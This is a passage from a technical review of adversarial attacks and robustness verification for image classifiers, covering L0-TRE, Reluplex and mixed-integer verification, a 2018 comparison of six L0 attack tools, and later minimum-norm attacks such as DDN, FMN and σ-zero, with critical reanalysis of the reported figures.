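Ruan and colleagues count a whole batch as one query, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images together. If each forward pass is counted as a query, ranking the individual pixels of one MNIST image takes 3,136 queries. Ruan and colleagues also prove that finding the exact L0 radius is NP-hard.

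### How close the first estimate came

Ruan and colleagues tested L0-TRE on a small network that classifies MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with 98.73% accuracy. They ran it on 5,300 images, with t up to 3. Their estimate for each image is the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds. At t = 1, which took less than 0.1 seconds per image, the average estimate was 1.97, only about 6% below the final value of 2.1.

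That comparison makes the first round look more precise than it was. At t = 1 the lower bound can't exceed 1, so an average midpoint of 1.97 means the average upper bound was at least 2.94. The adversarial examples L0-TRE had found by then changed about three pixels or more on average.

Errors on single images can also be much larger than the average. Ruan and colleagues singled out a worst-case image whose first upper bound was 27 pixels. At t = 1 the gap between its bounds was 26, so the midpoint was 14. At t = 2 the gap fell to 1, showing that two or three pixels were enough. The second round narrows the estimate considerably for an image like this, but it takes hundreds of times as many forward passes.

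Ruan and colleagues stopped at t = 2 on a larger MNIST network with full-size images and tens of thousands of hidden neurons. They report tight estimates for most of the 2,400 images. When they compared L0-TRE as an attack with JSMA and CW, they stopped at t = 1, where even a valid lower bound rules out only changes to a single pixel.

### Where the lower bound can fail

L0-TRE's upper bounds need no assumptions, because each one comes with an adversarial example that anyone can check. The lower bounds are less secure.

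One problem with L0-TRE is that it checks whether the label changes only at points on a grid, so it can miss a change between them. Ruan and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant K to limit how much the grid can miss. In L2, with t changing pixels and a grid spacing of ε, the true lowest confidence can be at most K · (ε/2) · √t below the lowest confidence on the grid. With one pixel, ε = 0.25 and K = 4, this margin is 0.5, so a label's confidence could stay at or above 70% on the grid but fall to 20% between two grid points. The margin shrinks as the grid gets finer, but L0-TRE doesn't subtract it before checking whether the label changes.

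The ranking causes a separate problem that a finer grid wouldn't solve. Suppose changing pixel A lowers the network's confidence in the correct class from 90% to 45%, but no other class gets more than 20%, so the label stays correct. Changing pixel B lowers confidence in the correct class only to 48%, but gives one wrong class 50%, so the label changes. A ranks first because it causes the larger fall in confidence. L0-TRE checks A, finds that the label is still correct and raises the lower bound to 1, even though changing B alone would fool the network.

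Ruan and colleagues' proof assumes that if any set of t pixels can change the label, the top-ranked set can too. This is true with two classes, where the label changes once its confidence falls below 50%. With ten classes, the assumption is guaranteed to hold only if the top-ranked set leaves the correct class above 50%, because then no set can make another class overtake it. Checking the label of every grid image would solve the problem with little extra work, because the network has already processed those images.

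### Using Reluplex to test CW

Exact solvers don't need a grid. They work with networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, and finding the nearest adversarial example is much easier. But k units have up to 2^k on-off combinations, so solvers try to rule out large groups of them at once.

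In the study of provably minimal adversarial examples described earlier, Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to measure how far CW's results were from the true minimum. They kept halving the range that could contain the minimum until it was less than 0.001 wide. Starting from a CW distance of 0.063, this takes six halvings.

Besides the L∞ test on an ordinary network, Carlini and colleagues ran the test in L1, and on a copy of the network that they had adversarially trained. Each row of the table covers 90 cases, and the means include only the solved ones.

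| Network and distance | Cases solved | Mean distance, CW | Mean proved minimum | Average reduction per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusions from the second row, because six cases are too few. L1 is harder for Reluplex because each of the 784 pixels needs an extra ReLU to represent the size of its change. The starting distances are also larger, so narrowing them down takes more rounds.

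In the last row, the two mean distances differ by only 1.2%, but the average reduction per case is 6.3%. CW's largest relative errors must therefore have been on cases with small distances, which have little effect on the mean. Two attacks can have almost the same mean distance even if one is much worse on the most fragile images.

CW's errors also clustered by image. For one picture of a 9, on the adversarially trained network, the nearest adversarial example was between 21% and 47% closer than the one CW found, depending on the target. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets. Rerunning the attack with a different target may not help much on such an image.

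These errors hardly affected CW's measurement of the defence, because CW overestimated the distance by a similar proportion on both networks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved on both networks, adversarial training raised CW's mean distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, and the proved minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The proofs also showed that in seven of the 35 cases, training had moved the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%.

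Carlini and colleagues don't report how long the proofs took. The network had only about 20,000 weights and was 97% accurate, and Reluplex still failed to finish more than half of the L∞ cases on the ordinary version. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls this method the "ground truth attack". It describes the method as too slow for large networks and credits Tjeng and colleagues, among others, with making it more efficient.

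### The mixed-integer solver

Tjeng and colleagues turn the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output, and suppose z is known to lie between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit could be on or off, so the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with these conditions:

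- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z,
- y ≤ u · a,
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

If a = 0, the first two lines force y to be 0, so the unit is off. If a = 1, the first and last lines force y to equal z, so the unit is on. But if z can only lie between 0.2 and 3, the unit is always on and doesn't need the variable a.

Tighter limits on z therefore make the problem smaller. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate rough limits by adding up the largest and smallest possible inputs to each unit, then use a slower, more precise method only for the units that could still be either on or off. They also consider only images within the permitted distance of the original. Without that restriction, the average time on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image.

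Tjeng and colleagues' solver was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest L∞ changes on small MNIST networks. They tested larger networks at a fixed L∞ limit ε, which is easier because it doesn't require the exact minimum. The table compares their solver with projected gradient descent (PGD). "Provable training" minimises a proven upper bound on the network's loss, instead of its loss on the examples an attack has found. The error rates include images the network misclassifies without any attack.

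| Network | ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Error found by solver | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, provable training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, provable training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 136 s |
| CIFAR-10, provable training, small | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 22 s |
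| CIFAR-10, provable training, large | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 s |

A single figure in the solver's column is exact. A range means that the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on some images, which could be safe or vulnerable. Computing the first row took about ten hours for all 10,000 test images on eight processor cores.

In the first row, PGD missed about 11% of the images that the network classifies correctly but that an adversarial change within 0.1 can make it misclassify. The gap between PGD and the solver looks small, at 0.27 percentage points, because only 2.49% of the test images are of this kind. On the network with ε = 0.4, PGD missed about 43% of such images. PGD starts from a random point, so more restarts would probably have found adversarial changes for some of them.

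These are missed images, not excess distances, so they can't be set beside CW's 11.6%.

### Which networks the solver can handle

The number of ReLUs doesn't determine how long a proof takes. The large CIFAR-10 network has 107,496 of them, but on average only 1,906 could be either on or off within the permitted distance, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of images. An MNIST network with 500 ReLUs was much harder to verify. About 298 of its ReLUs could be either on or off, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of images and took 312 seconds on average.

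How a network is trained affects proof time more than its size does. The two MNIST networks with ε = 0.1 in the table have the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs. An average of 121 ReLUs were undecided after provable training, compared with 546 after adversarial training, and the proofs took about 39 times as long on the adversarially trained network.

Carlini and colleagues also noticed that their adversarially trained network was easier to verify than the ordinary one, with Reluplex solving 81 L∞ cases instead of 38. They counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each original image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. Tjeng and colleagues counted the ReLUs that could switch anywhere in the region being verified, which probably predicts the solver's workload better because a proof has to cover the whole region.

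Setting some of a trained network's weights to zero can make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues did this to 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's in the 500-unit network. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. But a proof about the modified network doesn't apply to the original.

All the larger networks in Tjeng and colleagues' tests were trained for robustness in some way. Their ordinary networks had only 40 or 60 hidden units, and Carlini and colleagues' networks had fewer than 100. Neither study therefore measures how close attacks come to the true minimum on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the kind most attack papers use. The times also come from late-2010s solvers and processors, so they are a poor guide to what newer verifiers can do.

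Where an exact solver can't finish, researchers can still compare an attack with a lower bound from a faster, approximate method, but a loose bound can make a good attack look bad. On Tjeng and colleagues' small networks, the best approximate lower bound in L∞ was less than half the true minimum, so even an attack that found the nearest adversarial example for every image would have seemed to make changes more than twice as large as necessary.

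## The 2018 comparison of six L0 tools

Ruan and colleagues tested L0-TRE as an attack alongside JSMA, CW, DLV, SafeCV and DeepGame, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that L0-TRE changed the fewest pixels on CIFAR-10, an average of 2.62, and did about as well as CW and DeepGame on MNIST. On MNIST, it was 18 times faster than JSMA, 100 times faster than CW, 357 times faster than SafeCV and 1,050 times faster than DLV.

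All six tools attacked the same networks on the same computer, so differences in accuracy or hardware can't explain the ranking. But each tool had its own limits on time, steps or distance, and some of these limits affected the results a lot.

The networks have the same layers as Carlini and Wagner's. The MNIST network has a test accuracy of 99.36%. The CIFAR-10 network labels 99.83% of its training images correctly but only 78.30% of the test images, so many test images probably lie close to a class boundary. This may be why several tools needed to change only three or four pixels.

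### The numbers behind the charts

Ruan and colleagues show the distances and times only as bar charts, both in the 2018 paper and in the 2019 conference version, which renames the tool DeepTRE. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) give numbers in a table in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, the paper that introduced DeepGame. The two 2018 papers probably report mostly the same runs, because their networks have the same accuracies, their experiments used the same model of graphics processor, and both give 2.62 pixels for L0-TRE.

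Each cell below gives the mean, then the standard deviation in brackets.

| Tool | Pixels changed, MNIST | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, MNIST | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 (2.48) | 2.86 (1.97) | 4.06 (1.62) | 5.12 (3.62) |
| CW | 7.07 (4.91) | 3.52 (2.67) | 17.06 (1.80) | 15.61 (5.84) |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 (6.15) | 2.62 (2.55) | 0.17 (0.06) | 0.25 (0.05) |
| DLV | 13.02 (5.34) | 3.52 (2.23) | 180.79 (64.01) | 157.72 (21.09) |
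| SafeCV | 27.96 (17.77) | 9.19 (9.42) | 12.37 (7.71) | 26.31 (78.38) |
| JSMA | 33.86 (22.07) | 19.61 (20.94) | 3.16 (2.62) | 0.79 (1.15) |

On MNIST, L0-TRE changed 53% more pixels than CW and 78% more than DeepGame, so calling the three comparable is generous.

L0-TRE's lead over DeepGame on CIFAR-10 is small, at an average of 0.24 fewer changed pixels. That is about twice the standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent and assume about 780 images each. Both tools attacked the same images, so a count of how often each one found the closer adversarial example would be more convincing, but neither paper gives one. L0-TRE's lead over CW is 0.90 pixels, which is too large to be chance.

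Neither paper gives medians, maximums or success rates. The standard deviations suggest that a few extreme cases distort some of the means. SafeCV's times on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation three times their mean, so the tool must have taken far longer on a few images than on the rest.

The table also allows a check of the speed claims. This one shows how many times longer each tool took than L0-TRE.

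| Tool | MNIST, reported | MNIST, from the table above | CIFAR-10, from the table above |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| DeepGame | – | 24 | 20 |
| SafeCV | 357 | 73 | 105 |
| CW | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| DLV | 1,050 | 1,063 | 631 |

The figures for JSMA, CW and DLV agree closely, but SafeCV's don't. At a ratio of 357, SafeCV would have taken about 61 seconds per MNIST image, five times as long as in the table. Its listed settings differ only in the "simulation cutoff", which is 100 in Ruan and colleagues' paper and 75 in Wu and colleagues'. Neither paper explains whether this could have such a large effect, so either ratio could be correct.

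L0-TRE's advantage over JSMA nearly disappears on CIFAR-10, where it was only three times faster. The ratio of 18 applies only to MNIST.

### CW: a tenth of the usual steps

Both papers ran CW untargeted, so it could, like L0-TRE, aim for any wrong label. They limited it to 100 steps for each value of c, instead of the 1,000 in Carlini's L0 code, and set the learning rate to 0.1. A shorter search could make CW faster and its adversarial examples worse.

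Running only 100 steps may have had little effect on distance, because the learning rate was ten times the default. At that rate, 100 steps can move a pixel about as far as 1,000 steps normally would, and a black pixel needs about 76 steps to reach mid-grey. CW's mean on MNIST was also lower than the 8.5 pixels that Carlini and Wagner reported for the easiest target, but they used a different trained network. Only a rerun with more steps would show how many extra pixels CW changed because of the shorter search.

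The effect on time is easier to estimate, because the final search, which tries 31 values of c without success, may take up most of CW's running time. CW's times in this test fit that pattern, with a standard deviation on MNIST of only about a tenth of the mean. If the final search does take most of the time, CW would have taken nearly ten times as long with 1,000 steps, and L0-TRE's speed advantage would have been closer to 1,000-fold than 100-fold.

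Settings and hardware can change CW's time by at least this much. Combey and colleagues' CW runs on CIFAR-10 took about ten minutes per adversarial example, 38 times as long as the 15.61 seconds here.

### JSMA: nine targets and one average

JSMA can only target a chosen class. Ruan and colleagues write that they used it to target every class except the correct one, and Wu and colleagues describe it in almost the same words. Neither paper explains how the nine results for each image were reduced to one distance and one time.

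JSMA's distance in the 2018 comparison could be the average over all nine targets or the lowest of the nine. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the logit version of JSMA changed nearly three times as many pixels for a random target as for the easiest, so averaging could nearly triple the reported distance. Even if it did, JSMA would change roughly 12 pixels on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10 for the easiest target, more than L0-TRE.

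The time matters more. If 3.16 seconds covers all nine attacks, each one took 0.35 seconds, about twice as long as L0-TRE. On CIFAR-10, each would have taken 0.09 seconds, about a third of L0-TRE's time. JSMA has to try all nine targets to find the easiest, so reporting the time for nine attacks would be fair alongside the lowest distance but not alongside the average distance.

The papers also link to different programs for JSMA. Ruan and colleagues link to the version in CleverHans, while Wu and colleagues link to Foolbox, another library of attacks. Both papers list the same settings, which include only the pixel range and the word "logits". The step size is missing, as is whether JSMA scored single pixels or pairs. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans version 50 times faster by rewriting it, so the 18-fold difference could come entirely from the code.

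Using the logit version of JSMA may also have increased its MNIST distance, since the softmax version changed about a third as many pixels in Wiyatno and Xu's test.

### DLV: a time limit reported as a speed

Both papers gave DLV 30 seconds for each level of its search tree and 120 seconds in total. These limits could make DLV's adversarial examples worse, because the search may stop while it is still improving. They also make its running time hard to interpret, because DLV may find its best example in the first few seconds and spend the rest of the time looking for a better one.

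The 1,050-fold speed difference therefore results mostly from the time limit the testers chose. A limit of 12 seconds might have cut the ratio to about 100, though DLV might then have changed a few more pixels. To find out, the testers would have had to record DLV's best distance at several times during the search.

DLV also took longer than its time limit, averaging 181 seconds on MNIST and 158 on CIFAR-10. The limit may have covered only the tree search, or the program may have checked it only between steps.

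These results provide little evidence about the layer-by-layer search that Huang and colleagues designed DLV for. The test ran DLV in a mode called "sift_twoPlayer", whose name suggests that it picked pixels with SIFT and searched for changes as a two-player game, much as SafeCV does. DLV still changed less than half as many pixels as SafeCV on both datasets, but took far longer.

### DeepGame: giving up the guarantee

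For this test, Wu and colleagues ran DeepGame with A\* search, which changes the image one step at a time. For each partly changed image, it adds the distance so far to an estimate of the distance still needed to change the label, and continues from the image with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first adversarial example it finds is the nearest one on the grid.

Wu and colleagues deliberately made the estimate too high. This makes images that seem close to changing label look much better than the others, so the search reaches an adversarial example sooner. That example may not be the nearest, so DeepGame's distances in the table are upper bounds, like CW's. With a lower estimate, the search might have found closer examples but taken longer, though the paper doesn't show how much closer or how much longer.

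DeepGame grouped the pixels using a sensitivity measure adapted from L0-TRE, then searched for a good combination of changes. On MNIST, this extra search took 24 times as long as L0-TRE and cut the number of changed pixels by 44%. On CIFAR-10, it took 20 times as long and brought no improvement.

### L0-TRE: one pixel at a time

L0-TRE stopped at t = 1, so it ranked pixels by testing them individually rather than in pairs. This made it faster but probably increased the distances it found. It also used only two values per pixel, instead of the four in Ruan and colleagues' robustness tests. This halved the work of ranking the pixels but could miss a useful value between the two.

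With two values per pixel, L0-TRE has to test 1,568 versions of an MNIST image at t = 1 and about 1.2 million at t = 2, which is 783 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, going on to t = 2 would have taken about two minutes per image, close to DLV's time.

Stopping at t = 1 increased L0-TRE's average distance much more on MNIST than it could have on CIFAR-10. No attack can change fewer than one pixel, so more searching could lower L0-TRE's CIFAR-10 average by at most 1.62 pixels. On MNIST, DeepGame's result shows that the true average is probably at least four or five pixels lower than L0-TRE's.

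### How the papers counted pixels and failures

Wu and colleagues counted each changed CIFAR-10 pixel once, even if more than one of its three colour values changed. They note that DeepGame changes colour values separately, and say they counted whole pixels to match tools that don't.

This rule favours tools that change all three colours of a pixel together, because the second and third changes don't add to the count. L0-TRE's average of 2.62 pixels could mean between 2.62 and 7.86 changed colour values, and DeepGame's 2.86 could mean between 2.86 and 8.58. If L0-TRE usually changed all three colours and DeepGame usually changed one, DeepGame would have a much lower count of colour values. This can't be checked from the papers' averages without the adversarial images.

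The counting rule probably also hurts JSMA, which normally changes colour values one or two at a time. JSMA may spread its changes over many pixels, since it gains nothing from changing a second colour in the same pixel. The MNIST results don't depend on the rule because MNIST images have one value per pixel.

Failed attacks are a problem on both datasets. Wu and colleagues left out images that the network already misclassified, because some tools record a distance of zero for them and others don't. This avoids the problem that made Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 averages too low. But they averaged only over the adversarial examples that each tool produced within ten minutes, and they don't report how many attacks failed. Ruan and colleagues don't explain how they handled failed attacks.

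The tools were not equally likely to fail. DeepGame searched only for changes of up to 30 pixels, while L0-TRE had an "L0 upper bound" of 100, which was probably a similar limit. If DeepGame had failed on 5% of MNIST images, and each of those needed at least 31 changed pixels, its average with those images included would be at least 7.35 instead of 6.11, higher than CW's reported 7.07. Nothing in either paper suggests that DeepGame failed this often, but a success rate would have shown whether it did.

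### How much of the speed comes from hardware

L0-TRE suits graphics processors unusually well. It can test all 1,568 changed versions of an MNIST image at once because no test depends on another's result. JSMA and CW must finish each step before starting the next, so they use only a small part of the processor's capacity when they attack a single image.

Ruan and colleagues report that L0-TRE ran 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10 when run in parallel on a GPU instead of on a CPU. They list two pairs of processors, one running TensorFlow and the other Matlab, but don't say which pair gave which figure.

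Without these gains from the graphics processor, L0-TRE would take roughly 6.5 seconds per MNIST image and 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. It would then be slower than JSMA and DeepGame on both datasets, and slower than CW on CIFAR-10. This comparison overstates L0-TRE's disadvantage, because the other tools would probably slow down too, though probably by less, since they make less use of parallel processing.

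Counting queries gives another estimate. L0-TRE needs 1,568 forward passes to rank the pixels, perhaps 100 more to find an adversarial example, and some to remove unnecessary changes. CW's final search alone takes 31 × 100 steps with two queries each, or 6,200 queries, if the other settings stayed at their defaults. That is about four times as many as L0-TRE needs, but CW took 100 times as long. Parallel processing and programming would then account for a factor of up to about 27. The true factor is probably smaller because CW's earlier rounds add more queries.

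The difference between queries and time is even clearer for JSMA. If it changes 34 pixels in pairs with full-size steps, it needs 17 rounds of about three queries, or 51 queries per target. Nine targets take 459 queries, less than a third of L0-TRE's total, yet JSMA was 18 times slower on MNIST. Inefficient code and the scoring of pixel pairs probably account for much of its time.

L0-TRE's parallel speed comes from its algorithm as well as the hardware, and it gives someone with one image and one graphics processor an answer sooner. For thousands of images, JSMA and CW can also save time by processing many side by side. Carlini and Wagner made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster this way, and a similar gain for their L0 attack would remove most or all of L0-TRE's advantage over CW in this test.

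### What Ruan and colleagues can claim

Ruan and colleagues conclude that L0-TRE finds closer adversarial examples than existing attacks with less computation. The table supports this against JSMA, SafeCV and DLV, subject to the reservations above about how those tools ran, but against CW only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, CW and DeepGame found closer examples, and L0-TRE was faster partly because it stopped after ranking single pixels.

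L0-TRE's best result was finding adversarial examples in a quarter of a second or less without using gradients. On CIFAR-10, it changed about as few pixels as DeepGame and fewer than this shortened version of CW, both of which took much longer. It needs only the network's confidence scores, so it can attack networks whose parameters are hidden, which CW and JSMA can't do directly.

The speed ratios apply only to these programs, with these settings, on one GTX Titan Black graphics processor. The ratio for DLV mainly reflects a time limit, and the ratio for SafeCV differs fivefold between the two papers. The ratio for JSMA could be about 2 instead of 18 if the time given for JSMA covers nine attacks.

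Huang and Kwiatkowska also helped write the papers that introduced DLV, SafeCV, DeepGame and L0-TRE, so JSMA and CW were the only tools in the test from outside the group. The group chose the settings for JSMA and CW, and those settings could change the two tools' results substantially. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the group's own table shows CW changing fewer MNIST pixels than L0-TRE.

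## Later gradient attacks that use fewer model queries

In Carlini's code, the CW L2 attack can take 180,000 queries for one image and one target, because it repeats its search for each new value of c. The attacks below use a single run. Some adjust the permitted distance after each step, while others adjust the weight of the misclassification loss. At two queries per step, a run of 1,000 steps takes 2,000 queries.

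The distances in this table are the ones for which Scionis and colleagues used each attack.

| Attack | Distances | What it adjusts during the run |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | L2 | Permitted distance |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Permitted distance |
| APGD_min | L1, L2, L∞ | Permitted distance |
| ALMA | L1, L2 | Weight on misclassification |
| PDGD | L2 | Weight on misclassification |
| PDPGD | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Weight on misclassification |
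| σ-zero | L0 | Cutoff below which it removes changes |

### DDN and FMN: adjusting the permitted distance

The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), from Rony's 2019 paper, chooses the direction of the change and its size separately. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and move the image by a set length in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely.
2. Rescale the total change so that its L2 length equals the permitted distance ε.
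3. Check the label. If it is wrong, shrink ε, and if it is still correct, enlarge ε.

The following made-up run changes ε by 5% each time. The attack has access only to the label, not to the distance to the boundary in the third column.

| Step | Permitted distance ε | Distance to the boundary in this direction | Label | Next ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.98 | Wrong | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.96 | Correct | 0.998 |
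| 3 | 0.998 | 0.93 | Wrong | 0.948 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.90 | Wrong | 0.900 |

After four steps and eight queries, the closest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.948. Step 2 failed, but its gradient step still improved the direction. CW, by contrast, restarts from the original image whenever it tries a new c.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues introduced in 2021, lowers the rate during the run so that ε can settle. At a constant 5%, ε would keep jumping above and below the boundary. Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN sets ε with DeepFool's formula for the distance to a flat boundary. In L0, ε is a number of entries, so FMN keeps only the ε largest changes.

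In the original tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DDN reached L2 distances similar to CW's in as few as 100 steps, and found closer examples than DeepFool. Those 100 steps take about 200 queries, roughly 1/900 of the maximum in Carlini's code. Pintor and colleagues reported that FMN was faster than earlier L0, L1 and L∞ attacks and found closer examples, but in L2 it only matched the best existing attacks.

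### ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD: adjusting the penalty

ALMA and the two primal-dual attacks minimise a sum of distance and weighted loss, as CW does, but they change the weight during the attack. Their objective is the distance plus λ · g, where λ corresponds to CW's c and g is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The model's label is wrong when g is negative. The attacks raise λ while the label is correct and lower it once the label is wrong.

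Take a single black pixel u that starts with g = 2, and suppose that brightening it lowers g by 4 per unit. The label then changes at u = 0.5. Minimising u² + λ · (2 − 4u) gives u = 2λ. If λ starts at 0.5 and the attack adds 0.1 · g to it after each round, the search goes like this:

| Round | λ | u | g | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −2.00 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.600 | −0.40 | 0.260 |
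| 3 | 0.260 | 0.520 | −0.08 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.252 | 0.504 | −0.016 | 0.250 |

All four rounds give adversarial examples, and each is closer than the last. This requires a loss that can fall below zero, because CW's loss with κ = 0 stops at zero and λ would never come back down. This worked example lets u settle completely before λ changes, whereas the real attacks update both as they go and can overshoot.

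Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD) uses ordinary gradient steps, which suit the smooth L2 distance. Its proximal version, PDPGD, replaces the gradient of the distance with a shrinking step like EAD's, so it can also handle distances with corners or jumps. For L0, this step usually sets every change below a cutoff to zero. Scionis and colleagues replaced it with a step based on a smoother penalty to change fewer entries.

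The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA) adds a second penalty, which gets steeper if the model still labels the image correctly and the attack isn't making enough progress.

### APGD_min: a fixed-budget attack with a moving limit

Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD) is a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its step size automatically. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the best point so far. Finding a minimum distance with APGD normally requires running it at many values of ε. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack, APGD_min, that changes ε within one run.

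APGD_min gets its first ε from DeepFool's formula, as FMN does. After a success, ε shrinks towards the smallest distance found so far, and after a failure it grows. These adjustments get smaller during the run, as in FMN.

The attack changes its step size in proportion to ε. If ε falls from 0.020 to 0.016, a step of 0.005 becomes 0.004. Otherwise, steps that suited the original limit could be too large near the end. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step and restarts from its closest adversarial example. The L1 version keeps APGD's sparse steps and its exact method for staying within both the L1 limit and the valid pixel range.

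### FMN in L1 after 100 steps

In an October 2026 paper, Shirian and colleagues compared the L1 version of FMN with APGD and SLIDE, another fixed-budget L1 attack. They ran every attack for only 100 steps on all the CIFAR-10 test images that each network labelled correctly. The table gives success rates within an L1 distance of 4, without the cap on single entries that is the paper's main subject.

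| Network | FMN | APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.98% | 96.04% | 90.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 96.40% | 96.91% | 89.31% |

FMN and APGD were almost equal. On 1,000 of the ResNet18 images, the L1 version of AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% and FMN on 95.7%, so FMN still missed some adversarial examples.

Increasing FMN's steps from 100 to 500 raised its success rate only slightly, from 95.96% to 96.40% on a sample of 4,750 images. Giving APGD five starts instead of one, which also takes five times as much computation, raised its rate from 95.58% to 98.08%. Restarts might help FMN more than extra steps, but Shirian and colleagues varied only the number of steps for FMN.

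When Shirian and colleagues clipped every change to 16/255 after the attack had finished, only 3.83% of FMN's attacks still succeeded, compared with 46.72% of APGD's. Clipping probably hurts FMN more because FMN is designed to stop just past the decision boundary, while a fixed-budget attack can go further. With the same limit applied during its search, FMN succeeded on about 92% of images.

### How σ-zero counts changed entries smoothly

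FMN and PDPGD were designed for several distances, including L0. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents an untargeted attack that works only in L0 and needs white-box access.

CW avoids the jumps in L0 by running its L2 attack again and again with fewer free pixels. σ-zero instead replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

L0 ≈ Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ).

An unchanged entry adds 0 to the sum, and a large change adds almost 1. A smaller σ makes the approximation closer to a true count. The default is 0.001, which gives these values:

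| Change to one entry | Amount added | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Gradient descent therefore pulls a change of 0.01 towards zero about 1,000 times as hard as a change of 0.5. A squared L2 penalty instead pulls hardest on the largest changes.

σ-zero minimises this sum, divided by the number of entries d, plus a misclassification loss:

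max( f_y(x + δ) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x + δ), 0 ) + 1 if the label is still correct.

The extra 1 marks whether the attack has succeeded. It has no useful slope, so it doesn't affect the direction of the search. While the label is correct, dividing by d keeps the L0 term weak. On CIFAR-10, the term's slope for any one entry is at most about 0.007. Once the label is wrong, the loss is zero, and only the L0 term moves the image. The search can therefore switch between changing the label and removing changes without needing a constant c.

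### Gradient normalisation and the adaptive threshold

Before each step, σ-zero divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry. The input value with the largest absolute gradient then changes by the full step size, however large or small the network's gradients are. The step size starts at 1, enough to turn a black pixel white, and falls towards zero during the run.

The smooth L0 term alone would leave tiny changes in many entries, and each counts toward the true L0 distance. σ-zero therefore removes every change smaller than a threshold τ after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises by 1% of the step size when the model misclassifies the image, which removes more changes, and falls by the same amount when the model classifies it correctly.

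Suppose an image has four black pixels and the first normalised gradient is −1, −0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The attack moves against the gradient, so the changes are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The last pixel can't get darker, so it stays at 0. The threshold τ removes the change of 0.2, which leaves two changed pixels. If the label is now wrong, τ rises to about 0.31.

Only the L0 term acts in the next step. Its slopes are 0.002 for the first pixel and 0.016 for the second, which become 0.13 and 1 after normalisation. The second pixel returns to black, while the first falls to 0.87. If the label is still wrong, the L0 distance has fallen to 1. If the label is correct again, the misclassification loss returns and τ falls. σ-zero keeps the adversarial example with the fewest changed entries from the run.

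So σ-zero can restore a pixel and later change it again, which neither JSMA nor CW L0 can do.

### Which parts of σ-zero matter

Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the attack on two CIFAR-10 networks. These are the medians for one of them:

| Version | Median L0 |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 |
| No gradient normalisation | 65 |
| Fixed threshold, no normalisation | 505 |
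| No threshold | 3,070 |

(The paper labels this network C10, but the full attack's figures match those it gives elsewhere for C3, a network trained to resist L1 attacks.)

Without a threshold, σ-zero changed almost all of an image's 3,072 values. But adapting the threshold made almost no difference when the attack normalised its gradients. On the second network, the median number of changed values was 20 with an adaptive threshold and 21 with a fixed one. Adaptation mattered much more without normalisation. These results don't quite support the paper's claim that every component is essential. They also don't show how much the smooth L0 term contributes, because every version kept it.

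### The tests at 1,000 steps

Cinà and colleagues attacked the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets in batches of 32 on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. They ran each attack with its default settings for at most 1,000 steps. They counted colour values separately, recorded a failure as an infinite distance, and assigned a distance of zero to images that the network already misclassified. Because failures stay in the median, an attack can't improve its result by failing on difficult images.

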